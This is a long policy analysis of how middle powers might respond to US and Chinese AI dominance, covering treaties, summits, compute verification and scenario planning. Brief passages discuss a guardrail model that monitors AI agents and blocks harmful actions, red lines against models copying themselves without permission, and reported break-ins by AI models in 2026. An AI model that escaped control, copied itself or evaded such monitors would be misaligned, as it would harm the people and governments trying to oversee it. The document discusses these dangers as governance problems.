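Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, based in Montreal, is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own, unlike the goal-pursuing agents that most frontier developers train. It would only explain what it observed and estimate how likely statements were to be true. It could be used as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent sent an email or changed a file, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm and block it if the chance was too high.

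LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, or 2% to 3% of the cost of a leading training run. With that budget it can test its methods on open-weight models, but Bengio has said that a guardrail model would have to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. A full version would therefore need frontier-level training, and either governments would have to pay for it or an existing developer would have to do it. Somebody could also turn the full version into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer, so LawZero would have to protect it as carefully as any other frontier model.

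The record of earlier safety-minded entrants is discouraging. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, after Altman wrote that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. Both companies now lead the race they hoped to make safer. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. In Gan's model, too, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company.

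Anthropic has also influenced its rivals for the better. In September 2023 it published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. Anthropic was not the only influence, because the British government was asking companies for safety policies at the same time. But a company that has built a frontier model can show that a precaution is affordable, and this is more persuasive than a recommendation from outside.

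A public laboratory might keep to its purpose better than a company because it would have no investors expecting a return, but its government could still push it to release something impressive before an election. Governments that want a different technical approach can reduce this risk by paying for methods that any developer can adopt, and by supporting larger training runs only if the methods work on small models. LawZero's current work fits that description, and it contributes new ideas without yet competing at the frontier.

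### A seat in negotiations

Only a country with a frontier developer could offer to slow down if others did. *The IAEA Solution*, another formal model, describes a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. A country far behind has little to give up, while one that has almost caught up may prefer to keep racing.

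According to Belfield, allies could threaten to build their own model to get a place in an American-led project. Pooling their chip suppliers, researchers and energy would produce a competitor, and withholding these would slow the United States relative to China. Belfield considers this very much a second-best option. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, so Washington might not believe the threat.

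The nuclear precedent supports both sides. Britain, a middle power, helped negotiate the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly because it had weapons of its own to test. But France, another middle power, also had the bomb, which helped it stay outside the treaty, and it kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China, which was about to get the bomb, didn't sign either and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

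AI developers could face the same problem. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes companies that face a high risk of disaster and want to stop only if their rivals stop too. Each may keep going when it cannot see clearly what the others are doing, and every additional developer would give the rest one more rival to watch. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they work. An agreement that did limit speed would also have to cover any new European or Canadian laboratory, or the signatories would have an excuse to ignore the agreement. The laboratory's founders could promise from the start to accept whatever limits the leading developers accepted and to let inspectors verify compliance. They would still have something to offer in negotiations, and the leaders could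 not use the laboratory as a reason to keep racing.

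## Can other countries bring the United States and China to agree on limits?

A country without a frontier developer has little AI development of its own to slow down, but it can try to help the United States and China agree to slow down together. Smaller countries helped larger ones reach agreements on nuclear testing and ozone-depleting chemicals. They have had less success with AI. The United States and China have both signed declarations about AI, but neither has accepted an international limit on the capability of the models its companies may build.

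### What a third country can contribute

The simplest way other countries can help is by hosting talks. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But the two governments can also reach agreement without a mediator, as Presidents Biden and Xi did at a summit in Peru that November, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

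A third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, can also write the first draft of an agreement. The United States and China could each accept the same text more easily from a third country than from the other. China would probably see an American draft as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and the United States would see a Chinese draft as an attempt to end that lead.

The Astralis Foundation also suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties in verifying an agreement. Each leader would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and neither would take the other's word. Inspectors could start by counting chips, because the number of chips at a site determines how quickly it could break a limit on training:

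time = L / (n × r)

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model. If each H100 chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site with a million of them would reach the limit in 29 days. A site with 100,000 would need 289 days, and one with 10,000 about eight years. Inspectors would therefore have to check the largest sites roughly once a month, and a country would gain little by hiding a small one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also aims to detect the diversion of fresh weapons-usable uranium or plutonium within a month.

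But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. Inspectors would need a way to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers without seeing the model's weights, and nobody has yet shown one that would withstand a determined government's attempts to cheat. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

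Few countries are both neutral and competent. Britain has the most experienced government testers, but it is an American ally and a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both the American and the Chinese coalitions but has little experience with frontier models. A mixed team might be acceptable if the United States and China could each reject individual inspectors, as countries can with IAEA inspectors.

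Finally, a group of countries can bind itself first and press the rest to follow. Canada led such an effort on landmines, and most countries joined the resulting 1997 treaty, though the United States, China and Russia did not. A promise by middle powers not to build dangerous AI would put little pressure on anyone, since they are not about to build it. They would have more influence if they agreed to bar frontier models from their markets when the company selling them refused to admit inspectors.

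### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Four AI summits have tested how far hosting and drafting can go.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | To let governments test new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | To publish safety frameworks with limits on risk |
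| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with about 60 signatories | Refused | Signed | No comparable safety promise |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | To share data on how people use AI and test it in more languages |

At the Bletchley Park summit, Britain got the United States and China to acknowledge that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The resulting declaration set no limits, but the summit helped establish government testing and led to an international scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, for which about 30 countries nominated experts.

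The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers, later twenty, agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They included the Chinese company Zhipu, even though China's government did not sign the ministerial statement. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework.

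The companies decided for themselves whether they had kept their Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the commitments. Google said it had honoured them. There is no public record of a company cancelling a model to keep its commitments, though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

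Safety received less attention at the next two summits. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, as did Britain, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security. The New Delhi declaration attracted more signatures, including those of the United States and China, but it dealt mainly with access to AI and its benefits. The companies' new promises there were also much easier to keep than those made in Seoul.

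### The Paris declaration of November 2026

President Macron tried a smaller meeting, with about 50 participants, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A slightly later version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

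Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Japan's Sakana AI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The signatories agreed to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format;
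- share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control;
- give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This could be valuable because the EU's AI Act may not cover incidents that happen before a model goes on sale. The Dutch version adds verification to the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

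The declaration's weak point is independent testing. Developers promise to support it "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already refuses testers could claim to be complying. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. It may be most useful as a list of measures that governments could write into law, since Anthropic and OpenAI would find it awkward to oppose rules they have already endorsed.

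### Carney, Burnham and the G20

Nine days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the absence of global AI governance was "an enormous risk". EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that Carney proposed starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Carney had met Xi the day before. In its account of the meeting, Canada promised closer cooperation on AI governance but gave no timetable and named no organisation to carry it out.

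Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a more definite plan. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
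- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, which he said "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But none of the guardrails specifies when a developer would have to stop. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which will show whether Britain wants a real limit or another statement of principles.

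Britain is offering other countries the institute's help with testing, which gives them a practical reason to take part. But in the announcement, Burnham promised a cybersecurity bill and no law on frontier AI. A country that asks others to accept limits would be more convincing if it had already imposed them on companies selling in its own market.

The G20 is an attractive place to negotiate because both the United States and China belong to it. Turobov (2025) studied 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI in terms of competition, race or rivalry. This may reflect how diplomats write more than how governments behave, since any member can reject unfriendly wording.

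That need for consensus also makes it hard to agree on anything demanding. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 that linked AI to development, but the United States was not part of it. In September 2026, with the United States in the chair, all the members backed a quite different approach that relies on existing regulators rather than new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Britain would have to persuade the same governments to go much further within about a year.

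### Red lines first, inspectors next

Some campaigners want governments to begin by agreeing on red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do or be used for. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA and other groups launched in September 2025, gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, help with making biological weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are almost certain to miss.

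Under this plan, an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would follow the ban. The plan's supporters reason that politicians and voters can understand a ban more easily than a new technical agency, and that experts can fill in the details once governments have committed. The EU took this approach with the AI Act, which it passed before the AI Office existed or the Code of Practice had been written. The heads of the leading companies also expressed support at the New Delhi summit, where Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis called for a body like the IAEA and Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured red lines with enforcement.

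For nuclear weapons, the inspection agency came before the treaty. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its inspection work. Chemical weapons fit the plan better because the treaty came first. Governments signed the ban in 1993, and its inspectorate started work in 1997.

If governments agree on the red lines first, they may find later that they disagree about what crosses them. Everyone can oppose AI that escapes human control, but inspectors need to know what test result counts as a violation. Governments would have to decide, for example, whether a developer has broken the agreement if its model copies itself to another computer in one of 100 trials, or if it does so only after a tester tells it to. It would be safer to negotiate each ban together with a test for it, starting with one or two dangers that experts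 already know how to measure.

### How much did earlier treaties depend on the great powers?

Small countries played a real part in nuclear diplomacy. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. But serious progress came only when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

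The United States and the Soviet Union supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it mainly restricted other countries. The IAEA has wide powers to inspect countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to focus on the two most powerful countries, because they have most of the compute and the best models. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons, they checked each other's compliance rather than relying on neutral inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, their inspectors visited each other's bases. Third countries may therefore be less necessary for verifying AI limits than they hope.

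The ozone treaty is more encouraging. In 1983, the Nordic countries proposed worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in aerosols and refrigerators. The United States soon joined them and became the strongest supporter of a treaty, while the European Community resisted to protect its own producers. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, backed limits in 1986. The following year, 24 countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which the US Senate later approved by 83 to 0.

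The protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out, because members could not buy CFCs from them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members created a fund to help pay for substitutes. Middle powers could design a similar AI agreement that gives members chips and market access and places restrictions on everyone else.

But they could not copy the rule that brought the protocol into force. It required ratification by countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. The United States used about 30%, so no single country could meet the requirement. The United States has more than two-thirds of the AI compute added since 2022, so under a similar rule based on compute, it could bring a treaty into force alone or block one that every other country had ratified.

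Both cases suggest that middle powers can prepare a treaty and help spread it, but that at least one great power must want it. The United States wanted the ozone treaty because its government expected the health benefits to far exceed the costs, and because its companies could sell substitutes. A country that stopped training better models would have no obvious substitute for them, and would fear that its rival was continuing in secret.

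### Is an agreement possible before a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now. The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in capacity. Rapid progress may become feasible only after an AI-driven crisis makes the consequences of inaction too great to ignore, so governments and companies should plan what they would do after one.

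American policy supports this view. In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI." The same month, the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's appointment of a scientific panel on AI. At the APEC summit in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A Turkish report, Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". If Trump objects only to global bodies, he could still make a narrow deal with Beijing.

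China sounds more willing. At the same summit, Xi asked Trump to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. Beijing risks little by supporting international rules while Washington is certain to refuse them. China also did not sign the Paris declaration, though it is not binding. Middle powers could find out how serious China is by asking its leading developers to report incidents and accept outside testing on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI.

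Some historical evidence suggests that crises help countries reach agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the superpowers had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in only five months, but they could do so because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Covid-19 was a far larger emergency, yet countries did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations.

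Break-ins by American models in the summer of 2026 have already caused a small cross-border crisis. It led to a voluntary accord in Washington and the declaration in Paris, but to no binding international limit. A larger disaster might build more support for limits, but it might also make each government more determined to control the most powerful systems itself, particularly if it blamed the other side. Waiting for a disaster is therefore a poor plan, and Chatham House does not recommend it.

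Chatham House's later articles suggest that middle powers can do more. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) adds that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. Both articles are compatible with the March report if middle powers use the coming year mainly to prepare. Another reason to start now, according to Brookings, is that these countries tend to follow Washington when they have no framework of their own.

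Agreement on limits may not require a new organisation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think that rivalry and dysfunctional institutions hinder substantive cooperation, but conclude that the most realistic course is to strengthen existing international bodies and the links between them. For testing, that would mean building on the network of AI security institutes. This would avoid a long argument over a new agency, but no existing body has the right to enter a data centre.

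Middle powers could work on ways to verify limits without waiting for permission. In 1976 Sweden proposed that a group of scientists study how to detect underground nuclear tests, and the group spent two decades developing methods and running international trials. Countries signed a complete test ban in 1996. It is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network has more than 300 working stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. European governments could similarly let foreign inspectors practise on a public supercomputer such as Jupiter, have a second team try to hide forbidden training runs from them, and publish the results. If the inspectors repeatedly found the hidden runs, the United States and China would each have one less reason to say that the other could cheat.

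## How should a country choose when the course of AI is uncertain?

A treaty on limits may never come, and most of middle powers' other options take years to produce benefits. The value of those options depends on how AI develops in the meantime. For example, a national model six months behind the leaders is good value if progress is slowing but poor value if it is speeding up.

In October 2026, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed planning around two variables: how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Together, these variables give four possible worlds.

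| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

### Four worlds

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More computing power keeps producing large gains, and developers learn to block distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. American export controls hold, so the gap between American and Chinese models widens quickly. Washington can then keep the best models at home and has a reason to do so. The winners are the United States, its developers and the few countries whose suppliers they cannot replace. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find something the United States depends on them for, in the chip supply chain or elsewhere, so that Washington would be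 reluctant to cut them off. Forethought imagines an extreme version in which the United States produces 99% of the world's GDP.

Tiered Access combines a large premium with slower progress. This could happen if each improvement needed far more computing power than the last, so that only a few companies could afford it. The exporting government would have time to sort its customers, perhaps giving close allies the best models and everyone else a restricted version. Countries that deal with both powers would probably do badly. A sensible government would meet the exporter's security standards early and bargain for top-tier access for the users who most need it, such as those defending power grids and banks. A joint frontier laboratory also makes most sense in this scenario, because slower progress would make it easier to catch up with the leading models and a finished model would keep its value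 for longer.

In Transform or Die, AI gains new abilities quickly, and they spread within months. Nearly everyone can get a good model, so countries compete on how fast they can put it to use. Those with spare electricity, enough chips to run models and companies that can reorganise quickly gain the most. Countries that export work AI can do, such as call-centre services, lose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) predicts that AI will upend every country's economic and industrial strategies, and in this scenario that would happen before most governments had new ones ready. Governments would need to speed up adoption, support workers who lose their jobs and strengthen cyber defences, since attackers would have the same models.

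Adopt for Advantage is the calmest world. Models are cheap, similar to one another and slow to improve, much like other business software. Companies with good data and managers gain, while frontier developers struggle to recover their training costs. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are already good enough for most uses, from healthcare to shipping. Governments could focus on helping firms and public services use AI well, and regulators would have time to learn from their mistakes.

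### Where the evidence points

Progress is clearly fast. METR measures it by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's data and finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, with open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. These figures give one measure of the premium:

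ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about seven hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it may favor a short estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, but Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at about four months.

Countries that rely on open-weight models lag further behind the frontier if they refuse Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that even the best Chinese model trailed by more than half a year.

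Open-weight models are also cheaper. According to Mozilla, the best one in September cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. How far they trail closed models in quality depends on the test, as the two versions of the Intelligence Index showed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is tied to a particular era, so no single one can track the gap over time. They judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

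The American government's behaviour fits Chokepoint World better. In June it cut off foreign access to two models, though it soon relented, and over the summer it debated banning open models but decided against it. However, no single company is pulling ahead. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google close behind. But all three are subject to American export controls.

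Most office work and programming therefore seem closest to Transform or Die, and cybersecurity closer to Chokepoint World, though either could change. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 350 foreign-policy experts predicted how widely countries and companies would be able to build frontier AI by 2035. About 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build it, while 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale, so a plan based on the average forecast would fit what few of the experts expect.

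### Chatham House's four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) starts from four strategies rather than possible worlds. It came out before the June cut-off.

- **Specialise.** A country concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain, blocks foreign takeovers of its key companies and trades what they make for long-term access to models.
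- **Align.** It commits fully to the United States or China in return for access, security and lower costs.
- **Share.** Several countries buy computing power together, adopt common procurement rules and bargain as a group.
- **Hedge.** A country mixes suppliers, insists that their systems work together and builds its own only where independence is essential.

Specialising and aligning are most useful when the premium is large, because they help a country get something scarce. Hedging works best when the premium is small and there are good alternatives to switch to. Sharing can help in any of the four worlds, but Chatham House thinks it requires common threats, mutual trust and a way to enforce joint decisions, which take time to develop.

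Aligning with one superpower is the riskiest option. Chatham House calls it a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access, and advises countries to put the terms in writing and keep enough technical staff to be able to end the arrangement. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which exchanged money, energy and land for American chips and data centres. But the Emirates have not aligned fully, since K2 Think, one of their best-known AI models, was built on a Chinese one. A country that gave up such alternatives would have less bargaining power the next time the United States changed its policy.

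Japan, the main example of hedging, is also less independent than it sounds. It combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with domestic partners and Japanese-language models, so an American export order could still disrupt much of what it uses.

### Three countries

ASML already gives the Netherlands what the Carnegie framework recommends. Its monopoly would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, and the company should do reasonably well in the framework's other scenarios. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds a separate set of four futures from how interchangeable models become and how much capital they require, and finds that chip and compute suppliers win in all four.

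But Dutch income and leverage depend on the AI boom. If progress slowed, chipmakers would probably order fewer machines from ASML. The Netherlands would then need other companies that used AI well, so it has more reason to spend on adoption than on a second position in chips. It should also protect its existing position before a crisis. Screening the sale of the chipmaker Nexperia to its Chinese owner, for example, would have been much less disruptive than intervening afterwards. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers warned that production lines could stop, and the government suspended its order in November.

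South Korea's memory chips give it leverage when the premium is large. The value of its planned frontier project, which aims to compete with the best Chinese open-weight models, is less clear. If the premium is large, the resulting model will be well behind the leaders, and if it is small, Korean companies can download something similar for free. The model would mainly help users who cannot accept a Chinese one. On Raschka's figures, matching Kimi K3.1 Pro would give those users a model 84 days ahead of the best American open-weight one. That may matter to ministries and defence companies, but it is a modest return on 4.7 trillion won of public money. Most of the money will go on chips, though, which South Korea could use to run other models if its own disappointed.

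Brazil has no comparable chokepoint, but it has more than 200 million people and regulators who are willing to act. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in the country for a time, then agreed to inform users and let them opt out. Brazil could do this because Meta wanted Brazilian users and their data. It would have less leverage in Chokepoint World, where it would be asking for something scarce. The United States might also retaliate. In July 2025 President Trump announced 50% tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly because of court orders against American social media companies.

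Brazil does best when the premium is small. It can then adapt downloaded models to Brazilian Portuguese and regulate their use without much fear that a supplier will leave. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open-source models "significantly better" than reliance on proprietary ones. Lock-in is still a danger. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is repeating Huawei's approach to telecoms by giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American city whose policing comes to depend on a foreign vendor's algorithms. When civil society groups ask about errors, officials learn that the code is a trade secret, and challenging the vendor would risk financing and updates. Brazilian public bodies could insist on audit rights and portable data before signing such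 contracts.

If the premium turns out to be large, Brazil can offer mostly renewable electricity and some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths. It mines little of those reserves so far, so developing them would be a long-term investment.

### What holds up and what is a bet

A rough comparison of the main choices, on the arguments so far, looks like this:

| Choice | Chokepoint World | Tiered Access | Transform or Die | Adopt for Advantage |
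|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect an existing chokepoint | Very valuable | Valuable | Mainly earns income | Mainly earns income |
| Keep a second model ready to run | Keeps basic services going | Keeps basic services going | Nearly replaces the first | Nearly replaces the first |
| Train staff and speed up adoption | Useful, within limits on access | Useful | Essential | Very valuable |
| Build a national model | Weak insurance | Better insurance | Little gain over free models | Little gain over free models |
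| Build a joint frontier model | Valuable, but likely to fall behind | Best chance of success | Poor value | Poor value |
| Align fully with the United States | Valuable if it keeps its word | Valuable if it keeps its word | Unnecessary restriction | Unnecessary restriction |

The first three choices work however AI develops, while the last three work only if it develops in certain ways. Gahntz adds some cheaper measures that work in nearly every future, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

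Winter-Levy and colleagues go further and regard finding a chokepoint as valuable in almost every future. They cite Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles, both of which succeeded. Their argument is convincing for a country that already has a chokepoint, but trying to create one is risky. Japan spent roughly $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on "fifth-generation" computers for AI, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* recommends looking for a sector that AI progress depends on to have effects in the real world. That gives countries more options than chips alone, but they still have to guess which sector will be hard to bypass.

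The premium also limits what a country should pay for access. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects more to the suggestion that Europe should pay almost any price for frontier models than to the idea that it needs them. With a lag of three or four months, that objection is strong for ordinary business software but weaker for cyber defence.

### Weaknesses of the framework

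The two variables are not independent, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that faster progress would enlarge the premium even if the lag stayed the same. By the formula above, if task lengths doubled every two months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the best closed model would handle tasks about 4.6 times as long as the best open-weight one, up from 1.74. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a second reason: once AI does most AI research, the developer with the best model also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. Transform or Die may therefore be a stage on the way to Chokepoint World, and a government that felt safe because open-weight models were good enough could quickly lose that safety.

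The framework also mainly covers who gets the best models, with much less on whether those models are safe. Access and safety can conflict. A long lag hurts countries that are shut out, but it gives defenders who have the closed models more time to fix their software. They currently have six or seven months. Countries that help the United States move faster in return for access may also make the race more dangerous for themselves. An accident could change their access too. More than 60% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a serious one would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands.

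Finally, a government has to recognise which course AI is taking and act before that course changes. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions cannot keep up with AI. The European Commission took more than 17 months to go from announcing its gigafactories to opening the main tender. At Mozilla's rate, the length of tasks that closed models can handle would have grown about ninefold in that time. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, fears that middle powers will wait to secure chips and data centres until the need is obvious, and that China will then offer to build everything on terms that lock them in.

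Governments could save time by deciding in advance what would make them act. For example, a parliament could approve money for secure computing capacity now and release it if the best open-weight model it trusts falls more than nine months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. An AI security institute could measure the lag every quarter. Ministers would still have to choose the threshold, but they could debate it before an emergency.
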